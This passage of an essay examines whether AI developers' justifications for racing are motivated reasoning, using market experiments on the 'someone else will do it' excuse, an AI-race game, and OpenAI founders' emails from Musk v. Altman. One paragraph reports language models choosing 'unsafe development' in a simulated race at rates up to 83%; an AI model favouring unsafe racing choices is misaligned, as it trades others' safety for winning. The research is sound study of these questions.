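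Agents who never met their client leaned towards the client's interests by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for agents who sat beside theirs. The difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence is weak. If the effect is real, evaluators who work inside a laboratory might gradually come to see things as its staff do, even if another organisation pays them.

Medicine offers evidence from real work with far more money at stake. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They scored no worse on the usual measures of quality, and better on blinding (hiding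 from patients or researchers who receives which treatment).

A company can obtain a favourable result without any scientist misreading the data. It can compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave disappointing results unpublished. It may also fund drugs that already look promising, which would be selection rather than bias. Because sponsorship wasn't random, the review can't determine how much each of these contributes. It does show that the usual checks of a study's methods may miss the sponsor's influence. The same caution applies when an AI laboratory chooses which safety tests to run on its own models and what to compare the results with.

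### When the original reason disappears

Conscientious scientists kept working on the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, after their main reason for building it disappeared. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were far from building a weapon. Joseph Rotblat, who had helped start Britain's bomb project for the same reason, left the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, at the end of that year, but almost everyone else stayed.

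Rotblat wrote in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that the most common reason his colleagues gave him was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the bomb would work before debating its use. Others hoped that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few worried about their careers. The physicist Richard Feynman said in a 1981 BBC interview that he had joined because of the German threat, and that it didn't occur to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated.

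Feynman's account fits motivated reasoning less well than it first seems. He described having stopped asking the question, not twisting the evidence or finding a new argument. A busy person might stop asking without wishing to avoid the answer.

Historians disagree about how much weight to give each explanation. The war with Japan was still killing large numbers of people, which could have given scientists a good new reason to continue. Because of secrecy, many at Los Alamos didn't know what the investigators had found, and learned that the German threat was over only when Germany surrendered in May 1945. Some who stayed also had reservations. In July 1945, about seventy scientists, most of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard that urged moral restraint in using the bomb on Japan. Rotblat and Feynman were also recalling their motives some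 forty years later, when both had reasons to interpret the episode in a particular way.

The case shows that people can continue a project after their original argument for joining it has failed, but it can't show that they were wrong to continue. Anthropic's main justification has moved from safety research to influence over the industry, and that change is hard for an outsider to interpret for the same reason. People will give a new reason for doing the same work whether they have found a better argument or a convenient one. It would help to know whether they seriously considered stopping before adopting the new argument.

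### What psychologists still dispute

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews what is still uncertain after decades of research. Hutmacher and colleagues consider the basic effect robust, since researchers have found it many times with different topics and methods. It is harder to show that a wish caused the effect. People usually want their existing beliefs to be true, so when they reject unwelcome evidence, the reason might be the wish or the earlier belief. Kunda recounts that critics made the same objection in the 1970s.

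A simple example shows how a reasonable person can look biased. Suppose a study of a company's effect on the world is either perfectly reliable or no better than a coin toss, with equal probability. A reader is already 90% sure that the company does good. If the study finds that it does harm, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the study is reliable as

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

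If the same study had found that the company does good, the figure would be 64%. The reader has no preference for either conclusion but still trusts the study much less when it disagrees with them. The study does lower their confidence that the company does good, from 90% to 75%. A reader who started out 90% sure that the company does harm would judge the study in exactly the opposite way.

Examining criticism more harshly than praise does not by itself show that laboratory staff are engaged in motivated reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues note that it is reasonable to judge new evidence by one's existing beliefs, but only if one formed those beliefs in a reasonable way. A founder who became 90% confident that their work is net beneficial by reading mostly supportive arguments, and then uses that confidence to dismiss objections, carries the bias from that reading into their judgment of the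 objections.

Some experiments can partly separate wishes from beliefs. Hutmacher and colleagues describe one in which Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked people whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it. They then judged the quality of a fictitious study, some without knowing its result. Both their beliefs and their wishes influenced their judgments. In the tipping studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo checked what people expected beforehand. On average, people guessed that Black customers tipped slightly less, so their expectations can't explain why they judged the study that found a difference more harshly.

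Researchers also disagree about biased updating, the claim that people change their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. Some think the pattern is a statistical artefact of how the experiments are designed, while others have defended the finding. A third view is that people control which evidence they look at and how hard they examine it, but their beliefs then follow automatically. If so, a company would get more from controlling what its staff read and discuss than from asking them to weigh the evidence fairly afterwards.

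It is also unclear whether expertise protects people from bias. Stark and Milyavsky write that earlier research had found both lawyers and law students prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgments. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, auditors' answers did not differ by years of experience. Hutmacher and colleagues report that even clinical psychologists tend to look for information that fits the diagnosis they prefer. The studies they cite on reasoning ability have mixed results. Some find that good reasoners are less biased, others that they are better at defending what they already think, and others find no link between bias and stable personal traits.

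The best-known evidence that greater ability makes motivated reasoning worse has not held up well. Kahan and colleagues (2017) found that Americans who were good with numbers disagreed more along party lines about gun control data than those who were less good with numbers, but Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no such relationship in a large representative sample. The well-known "backfire effect", in which correcting a false belief makes people hold it more strongly, has also proved rare. Wood and Porter (2019) looked for it on 52 topics among more than 10,000 people and did not find it.

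These failures suggest that evidence can persuade developers, since people generally move towards it even when they dislike it. Hutmacher and colleagues add that feedback about bias and rewards for accuracy can both reduce motivated reasoning somewhat, and that people may eventually change their minds when the evidence against their view is overwhelming. But the bias is strongest when information is ambiguous, as it is about one company's effect on the AI race.

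### Critics have interests too

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, faculty and students at Boston University's Mind and Morality Lab, argue in a 2026 essay that if interests shape judgment, they should also shape the judgment of people who oppose AI companies. They think that AI executives have come to believe their own hype, but that many academics, writers and artists are also reasoning from their interests. AI threatens their incomes and could make their skills less special. In some circles, opposing AI is also seen as a sign of moral seriousness, and dissenters risk attack from their own side.

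Their clearest example is the claim that using chatbots is an environmental disaster. They calculate that a year of heavy use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American's total emissions are about 14 tonnes. They note that data centres existed for decades before most critics worried about them, and argue that the complaint spread once people disliked AI for other reasons. They are more concerned about the industry's future growth, though they think its overall effect is uncertain.

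Kumar and colleagues infer motivated reasoning from the weakness of critics' arguments and the critics' obvious interests, but they don't measure motives. Others make the same kind of inference about developers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the inference doesn't refute anyone. They consider some criticisms stronger, including those about mass unemployment, unchecked power for whoever controls AI, and human extinction.

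The essay is mostly about other people, but critics who argue that frontier laboratories make a catastrophe more likely also have interests that may shape their judgment. Their reputations rest on their warnings, and a campaigner's salary may depend on donors who fear AI. Someone who turned down a laboratory job on principle has a reason to hope the principle was right, especially now that former classmates have grown rich from their laboratory shares.

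In Moore and colleagues' experiments, agents paid a fixed fee also favoured their clients, so the results give little support for trusting critics more because they have much less money at stake. Belonging to a campaign could influence a person in much the same way as belonging to a company. A very large fortune may still have an effect that small experimental payments do not, but nobody has measured how large it is.

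The bias may be stronger on one side than the other, but since both sides are subject to it, neither can win the dispute just by accusing the other of motivated reasoning.

### A test on AI developers

None of the studies described here included AI developers as a group. The participants were mainly students, debaters, accountants, medical researchers and online survey respondents. Most of the experiments lasted less than a day, and people could drop their assigned role afterwards without losing friends or a career. Developers have far more at stake, which could strengthen the bias. They also have a stronger reason to be right, since they and their families would die in the catastrophe they fear. The existing experiments can't show which of these matters more.

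Researchers could test whether people on either side of the debate judge a study's method by its result. They could recruit staff at several laboratories, campaigners against those laboratories, and experts who work for neither. Everyone would read the design of a study that estimated how much one company had sped up AI development. Half of each group would also read a result, either that the company had made little difference or that it had made a large one. Both sides would be judging the method by its result if staff thought less of the design only after learning that their company had sped up development, and campaigners only after learning that it hadn't.

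To separate wishes from earlier beliefs, the researchers would also have to ask people beforehand what they expected the study to find and what they hoped it would find.

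## Experiments on competition and the excuse that someone else will do it

The claim that someone else would do the work anyway is a premise of the frontier argument, but people also use it to excuse selfish behaviour. Economists have studied this excuse in laboratory markets where a trade earns the traders money and harms an outsider. In these markets, unlike in the AI industry, the experimenter knows how much harm each trade does and can decide whether someone else could make the trade instead.

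In an influential early experiment, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people €10 to let a mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research and would have died without the experiment, but the researchers bought and looked after the ones that participants saved. Of the people who decided alone, 46% took the money. Others entered a market where buyers and sellers bargained over how to split €20, and a deal meant that the mouse died. In the market, 76% were willing to let a mouse die. Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower people's moral values.

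Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, objected that in Falk and Szech's experiment the people who decided alone chose only once, while the market ran for ten rounds. Falk and Szech had also used the lowest price that each person accepted in any round, so someone who refused nine times and accepted once counted as willing. Bartling and colleagues therefore varied the market and the repetition separately, in a study of 666 people. Participants who took the money, up to 20 Swiss francs, cancelled a 60-franc donation towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The researchers found the original gap again when they compared a single private decision with a repeated market, but they attributed it to the repetition, not the market.

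The dispute isn't settled. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) gave four rounds both to people deciding alone and to people in a market. Of those deciding alone, 59% cancelled a charitable donation at least once for no more money than it was worth, compared with 89% of those in the market. Both repetition and the market made a difference in their data.

These results provide little evidence about the replacement excuse. In all of these markets, each person could make only one trade per round, so refusing usually did prevent some harm, and a participant who said "someone else will do it" would have been wrong.

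### A market in which anyone can be replaced

Ziegler and colleagues also built a market where refusing to trade achieved almost nothing. Five buyers and five sellers traded units of an imaginary product, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF, enough for four doses of measles vaccine. Everyone faced the same costs and values, and the profit that a buyer and seller could share shrank as trading went on, from up to €3.80 in the first trades to €0.20 in the last. In a practice round with no donations at stake, every group made every possible trade.

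The researchers ran three versions of the market, with 100 participants in each, and changed how much each person could trade:

| Limit per person | Possible trades in the market | Share of possible trades made | People who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 5 | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three units | 15 | 78.3% | 32% |
| No effective limit | 15 | 99% | 83% |

In the market with a limit, a person who held back from trading reduced the number of possible trades, while in the unlimited market anybody else could take the trade instead. The last three trades in the unlimited market earned the traders a total of €0.60 and cost UNICEF €4.50. When the same people decided alone, only 9% were willing to cancel a donation for €0.20.

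When nothing limited trading, even most of the people who cared more about the donations tried to trade. The researchers had measured beforehand how much money each participant wanted for cancelling a donation. In the unlimited market, 72% of those who cared more than the median tried to make the last trades, compared with 94% of those who cared less. The researchers then formed extra groups entirely from people with middling levels of concern, and told the members that the rest of their group was similar. These groups made 99.8% of the possible trades, even without the people who cared least.

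Selection therefore explains very little of this result. But the experimenters assigned people to markets, and AI developers choose where to work, so selection could still matter a great deal in the AI industry.

### Changing what people expect of others

If people traded because they expected others to replace them, changing that expectation should change how much they trade. Ziegler and colleagues tested this just before the thirteenth of the fifteen trades in an unlimited market. They showed some participants figures from an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 people had tried to make that trade, and showed others figures from a session in which nobody had. The researchers used real figures in both cases and warned participants in the instructions that the earlier market might have had slightly different rules.

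Participants who saw the high figures expected about 7.3 of the nine other traders to try, while those who saw the low figures expected about 3.6. Among the people whose turn it was to make the first offers, 70% of those who saw the high figures tried to trade, compared with 44% of those who saw the low figures. Expecting more of the others to trade therefore made people more likely to try it themselves.

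It is a little less certain that the thought of being replaced was the reason, because people may also copy others or take their behaviour as permission. In a market with a limit of three units, where holding back did reduce the total that the market could trade, participants who expected more trading from others still traded more themselves. The researchers asked some participants directly how likely it was that the next trade depended on them. Their answers were unrelated to how many other traders they expected to be active, and did not show the same link with their own trading. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the question was too hard to answer in the middle of a market.

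After the markets with several units per person, participants also underestimated how much their peers cared about the donations. They had seen almost everyone trade and inferred that hardly any of them minded. The head of an AI company who judges rivals' attitudes to safety by how fast they race could make the same mistake, since a rival who is worried but feels replaceable would race too.

### What traders thought of the trades

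After the markets, participants judged how socially appropriate it was to cancel a donation in return for €1. They earned a bonus if they gave the most common answer in their session, so the question measured what they thought the shared norm was. The average answer in all three markets was "somewhat socially inappropriate" or worse, and the differences between markets were not statistically significant. One participant wrote that the selfishness had "almost made me cry".

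Participants in the unlimited market behaved almost as if the donations were worthless, but they judged the trades much as everyone else did. They seem to have acted against a standard they still recognised. This counts against the simple self-deception explanation, in which people who profit from something harmful come to think it acceptable.

This evidence is limited because people can report a norm accurately without privately sharing it, and because the question concerned a payment of €1, not the few cents available in the last trades. The amount people privately wanted for cancelling a donation also fell by about 20 cents after the unlimited market. But it fell by nearly as much after the market with a limit of three units, so this change can't explain why 83% of people attempted the worst trades in one market and 32% in the other.

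A clear norm did not restrain these traders, although earlier work had suggested that it might. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper, reported that people did not use the replacement excuse when a norm condemned the selfish act. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do it instead. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) describes the data only as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. If that is right, the excuse should work especially well in AI development, where no settled norm condemns building more capable models. Some researchers consider it reckless, while investors and many governments reward it.

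The excuse can also change what people consider acceptable. For *Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary draft, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) surveyed 2,369 people in Germany about three purchases. One was a choice between a flight from Munich to Paris and a train that cost €25 more but emitted far less carbon dioxide. The researchers carried out one of the choices for one in five participants. If the participant had picked the cheaper product, they received the price difference in cash. Otherwise, the researchers paid for an equivalent cut in emissions.

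Some participants also read that someone else might take the flight if they didn't. This made them more likely to choose the more polluting option, especially for travel and clothing, and a smaller saving was enough to make them switch to it. They also thought more people would choose it and changed their view of how acceptable it was.

In Ziegler's markets, participants could be replaced, but nobody told them that this justified their choices. Danzer and Holzmann did give participants that justification, and participants' judgments changed along with their choices. AI developers work among competitors and also read and repeat the argument that someone else would build the technology. The steady moral judgments in Ziegler's experiment are therefore weak evidence that developers' judgments would stay the same.

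### Telling a true claim from an excuse

In the unlimited market, someone else would nearly always have made the trade. Groups made 99% of the possible trades, so a person who refused would have saved hardly any vaccine. Someone who cared only about the outcome could therefore have taken the few cents with a clear conscience. An observer could not have distinguished that person from someone who didn't care about vaccines at all, who would have made the same trade and could have given the same reason.

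As in the race models, the claim that someone else would do it was also partly self-fulfilling. Participants together cancelled donations that most of them would have refused to cancel alone at that price, and each could correctly say that refusing would have changed nothing.

An experimenter can separate the two cases by changing whether the claim is true while keeping the profit the same. The unlimited market and the market with a limit of three units offered identical gains. Someone who only wanted an excuse, accurate or not, would have traded heavily in both, but attempts at the worst trades were far more common where the claim was true. This suggests people paid attention to the facts, although an excuse also works better when it is believable.

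Ziegler and colleagues also compared the traders' expectations with those of 41 spectators who had nothing to gain from the trades. The spectators followed the same screens as the traders and predicted how many people would try to make each trade. If the traders had been exaggerating how replaceable they were, they should have predicted clearly more activity than the spectators did. They predicted only slightly more, the difference was not statistically significant, and their expectations about each other were largely right.

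When deciding alone, some participants refused to cancel a donation even for more money than it was worth. Someone who cared only about results could have taken the money, replaced the donation and kept the rest, so these participants were apparently following a principle against cancelling donations. Yet in the unlimited market they behaved much like everyone else. For them, "it makes no difference" looks more like a convenient reason than their usual way of reasoning.

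Danzer and Holzmann kept the facts the same and changed only the wording. A comparison group learned that tickets were still available, that the flight would definitely take place and that other people faced the same choice. Adding a sentence about someone else taking the flight gave people almost no new information, but it still affected their choices. In another version, people read that the seat might stay empty, which implies the opposite about what others will do, and the effect was even larger. People seem to have welcomed either reason for taking the cheaper product. But both sentences also repeated that the flight would take place anyway, so they may also have made a genuine consideration more prominent.

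Researchers cannot add or remove the replacement claim in the AI industry, but they could compare staff with spectators. Forecasters with no stake in any laboratory could estimate how long rivals would take to fill the gap if one company stopped. If staff at several companies consistently expected rivals to replace their own company much faster than the forecasters expected, that would suggest the claim was an excuse. If the two groups agreed, the claim would be more credible, though staff might still welcome it for selfish reasons.

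### An experimental AI race

Unlike the market experiments, Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment involved a race. Pairs of people ran two imaginary companies competing for "technological supremacy". Each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2.

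Unsafe choices put the winner's earnings at risk. The chance of losing everything was

$$\text{maximum risk} \times \frac{\text{unsafe choices}}{\text{rounds played}}$$

with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who lost the race kept their small earnings from each round whatever they had done.

Under these rules, an unsafe choice is not necessarily careless, because a little unsafe play can raise a player's average score a lot. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins the whole prize but has a 10% risk of losing everything, and so earns about 99 points on average. Nine unsafe choices also win the prize, but the risk of losing everything rises to 90% and the average falls to about 12 points.

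The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played, but it did not. They added the 10% group after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model, and its players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time.

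The findings about competition came from unplanned analyses of decisions by 338 participants. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one, controlling for the player's own last move and position. This was the clearest pattern in the data. But each player's choice depended on everything both had done before, so the researchers do not claim that the rival's last move caused the player's next one.

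The evidence about falling behind is weaker, and it gives only thin support to the title claim of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. When both players had just played safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development than those who were ahead, but this pattern was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. When players had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction.

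The experiment also had no group that played without a competitor. Only the maximum risk differed, so the results can't test the formal race models' prediction about how much competition itself adds to unsafe choices. Han has received funding for work on this subject from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. There is little sign that the funding influenced how the researchers presented these results, since they openly reported that their main predictions had failed.

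Language models play the same game very differently from one another. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and compared their first five rounds with those of the human players. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%. Humans averaged 56%, but they varied far more than any single model and showed all eleven patterns of play the researchers identified.

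These figures are not evidence of how the companies behind the models would act. The models may not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time.

### Stakes, expertise and belief

Participants in Ziegler's experiments earned about €20 on average, and the largest possible bonus in the AI race experiment was £5. Most participants in the market experiments were students, and the AI race experiment used online volunteers. An experienced AI researcher understands the technology and would lose far more by leaving the field, but also has more reason to fear the outcome. Higher stakes could make the excuse that someone else will do it more tempting, or make people examine it more carefully.

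In the AI race experiment, an unsafe choice could directly harm only the player who made it, so the experiment is a poor guide to how developers weigh a danger to everyone else. The market experiments did include harm to outsiders, but whoever took over a refused trade did exactly as much damage as the person who refused it would have done. Participants could therefore honestly claim, at most, that their trading made no difference.

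Frontier developers claim not just that another company would take their place, but that it would be less careful, so their own presence makes the world safer. Participants in the market experiments could not trade more carefully than others or spend part of their profit on reducing the harm. The researchers asked them what they expected others to do and what they considered appropriate, but not whether they believed their taking part had made the world better off.

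## What laboratory leaders have said in public and in private

The founders of OpenAI wrote down why they thought it would be good for the world if they helped develop AI. In 2024 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, sued the company, his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the non-profit mission to which he had given $38 million. During the case, the two sides released some of the founders' private emails and texts from 2015 to 2022, along with pages of Brockman's private journal.

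On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The judge dismissed his claims on that ground, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise. Musk said he would appeal (International Business Times Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

### What the released messages can show

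Musk and OpenAI each released what helped their own case. Musk's lawyers quoted him as saying on a 2017 call that OpenAI should remain a "philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints notes of the call, in which he immediately added that it should be a "B-corp or C-corp or something". A C-corp is an ordinary American company, and a B-corp is a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. But OpenAI's reply does not address an entry in Brockman's notes in which he asked himself, "Financially, what would take me to $1B?" Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* reproduces the entry.

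*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is an online compilation of emails from both sides. One commenter there, who has read other leaked emails, thinks that powerful people save sensitive conversations for the phone. Another replies that OpenAI's founders had long, reflective discussions about AI from the start. The founders may have discussed subjects that don't appear in the emails.

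Most of the messages were also written to someone the writer wanted to please. Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever were often writing to Musk, who feared AI and supplied most of their money, so they had a reason to stress the danger and the mission. Brockman's journal is the main exception. The lawsuit also revealed far more of the private writing of OpenAI's founders than of other laboratory leaders. Hassabis and Zuckerberg may have written equally awkward things in private.

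### Each new company as an answer to an older one

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind came before the other laboratories, so its founders were not reacting to any of them. The OpenAI messages describe it only from its rivals' point of view.

OpenAI began with distrust of Google. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".

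Altman made the replacement argument in this private email before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent it later to defend a fortune or a job. That counts against the simplest version of the motivated-reasoning explanation. But in the same short email he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose researchers would earn start-up-like pay if it worked. Because he presented the argument together with the plan it justified, the email can't show whether he would have found the argument convincing without the plan.

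Musk testified that the idea for OpenAI came from a quarrel with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source non-profit. This is Musk's own account of a private conversation, given years later in a lawsuit he wanted to win. His emails from the time do show that he was afraid. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news".

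In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most work at least as well as people.) They gave no reason for suspecting Hassabis in particular. When a reader of the compilation asked for one, others guessed, citing Google's purchase of DeepMind and Hassabis's skill at Diplomacy, a board game that rewards betrayal.

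The founders also believed that Google had very little competition. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent in 2015 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed hopelessly far ahead (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). If they were right, OpenAI helped to start a race rather than adding a more careful company to an existing one. That might still have been worthwhile if a Google monopoly was the greater danger, but preventing a monopoly is a different benefit from reducing the dangers of a race that would have happened anyway.

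The rivalry affected OpenAI from the day of its public launch, 11 December 2015, when Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founding team got an extra $100,000 each the next day. Ten weeks later Brockman sent Musk a list of what other laboratories were paying. Musk answered that OpenAI should pay more, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

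On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court papers, also warned Musk that publishing AI research openly could increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever replied 48 minutes later. He agreed that open publication could help a reckless developer if AI improved very suddenly, and concluded that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building AGI. Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever's answer was reasonable but narrow, since it did not consider whether a new competitor would make Google hurry.

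The later laboratories came out of OpenAI. Seven of its leaders left to form Anthropic (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*, 2026). Anthropic's *Core views*, published two years after the founding, stressed the need for safety research on the strongest models. Because of that delay, it is weaker evidence of the founders' motives than an email from 2020 would be. Still, leaving to start a rival suggests they thought they could do the work better elsewhere.

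Musk launched xAI in 2023 as a competitor to OpenAI, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. In a text to Altman the previous October, he had called OpenAI's $20 billion valuation "a bait and switch", a complaint about money and broken faith rather than safety. OpenAI's leaders said in a 2024 statement that Musk "told us we would fail, started a competitor, and then sued us", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

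Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company named for what it intends to build. At the trial, Musk's lawyers used Sutskever's testimony to attack Altman's credibility. This suggests that Sutskever and Altman distrusted each other, but not that distrust was why Sutskever helped start the new company.

Altman, Musk and Sutskever argued in 2017 about who should control OpenAI, and each has since led a different laboratory. In the race model of Armstrong and his colleagues, the danger grows with the teams' enmity towards one another. OpenAI's founders gave such enmity as their reason for starting it. A founder who believes that a rival's success would be a catastrophe has a good reason to start a company, and later a reason to take risks to win.

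### Danger, money and the moral high ground

OpenAI's founders described the danger of AI in much the same way in private and in public. On a call in September 2017, Sutskever suggested that the mission should be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI" ("ex risk" means the risk of human extinction). In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should not destroy the world in a close race. OpenAI's Charter promised something similar that April. This consistency is strong evidence that the founders did not make up the danger for the public. It doesn't show that they were right about how to respond to it, because people who had deceived themselves would also say the same thing in private and in public.

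They knew that their principles were useful. In his January email, Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's "biggest tool". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit, put more effort into safety and offer governments unbiased advice. Musk had said on the September call that it was "absolutely vital" not to lose it. When drafting the launch announcement in 2015, he told Altman that its whole point was to attract talented people. Someone can sincerely hold a principle that also helps with recruitment, but when the principle and the advantage favour the same action, outsiders can't tell which of them motivated it.

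OpenAI's public explanation of its openness left out part of the private one. In March 2016, Brockman wrote in draft answers for the magazine *Wired* that giving away research was best for now but might become dangerous later. Sutskever had made the same point in January, but he had also called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", which Brockman did not mention. What Brockman wrote was true, so the omission is only weak evidence of strategic speech.

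The clearest evidence of motivated reasoning comes from two of OpenAI's founders, writing about their own decisions. In 2017 the founders were negotiating a new for-profit company, and Musk wanted more than half the shares and initial control. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk and Altman in an email headed "Honest Thoughts" that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years "drive our decisions". They wrote that they had not objected to Musk's terms because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?"

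The founders had stopped asking whether Musk's control would be safe, rather than arguing themselves into believing it would be. This resembles Feynman's account of his time at Los Alamos, except that the founders named money as a reason. Sending the email also went against their own interests. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had "had enough" and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. The episode shows both that a financial stake distorted the founders' judgment and that they could notice this within weeks and say so. However, their shares were only a proposal at the time, and such an email would be harder to write with billions of dollars already in hand.

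Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, adding, "Your stated reasons have changed." Giving new reasons for the same conclusion is one sign of motivated reasoning, but this conclusion was about a job title, and the observers were Altman's partners in a tense negotiation. In the same email, they praised him for standing his ground on who would control AGI.

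The founders were not fully open with Musk about the company's structure. The day after "Honest Thoughts", Altman wrote to Musk that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 6 November Brockman wrote in his journal, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they became a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled before the trial that the notes could suggest an intention to deceive, but it finds other readings possible, some perhaps innocent.

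OpenAI argues that Brockman was refusing to make a false promise, and the sentence fits that reading well. But he also wrote that Musk could "correctly" say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit company without him. This is evidence that the business partners spoke strategically to each other. It is weak evidence on whether they misled anyone about the dangers of AI, on which their private and public statements agree.

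OpenAI's founders tended to be optimistic in their forecasts. In July 2017 Sutskever expected to "completely solve" adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) by the end of August. He expected robotics to be solved within three years and thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI has since committed about 75 times as much to computing. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. Motivated reasoning would predict such forecasts, because underestimating the cost and the safety problem made the project look more attractive. But the founders were also reporting to a funder, which may have given them another reason to sound optimistic, and the mistake about robotics suggests that they were optimistic about technical problems in general.

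One released email raises the possibility that OpenAI was doing harm. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google and that continuing to publish its research "might in fact be making things worse" by giving Google free help. The most promising remedy he could think of was to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would pay for the research. Musk called him "exactly right". Brockman, writing the same night about Google's lead, wanted "a major expansion of OpenAI". Each man's solution would have enlarged an organisation he already belonged to, and nobody in the exchange suggested that OpenAI might do more good by staying small or closing.

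Musk later accused his former partners at OpenAI of something like self-deception. In December 2018 he gave OpenAI no chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change. He compared it to Blue Origin, a rocket company whose owner, he said, was too egotistical to see that it was hopelessly behind. OpenAI then raised billions of dollars and released ChatGPT. Musk's forecast was not strictly wrong, because the dramatic change did happen, but his theory about his former partners' egos poorly predicted whether they would succeed.

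### Musk and Altman under oath

At the trial, Musk argued that AI would avoid "killing us all" only if no one seeking to profit from it controlled it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. His private record also conflicts with this principle. In November 2015, before OpenAI's launch, he wrote that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", and in 2017 he sought a majority stake in a for-profit version of OpenAI.

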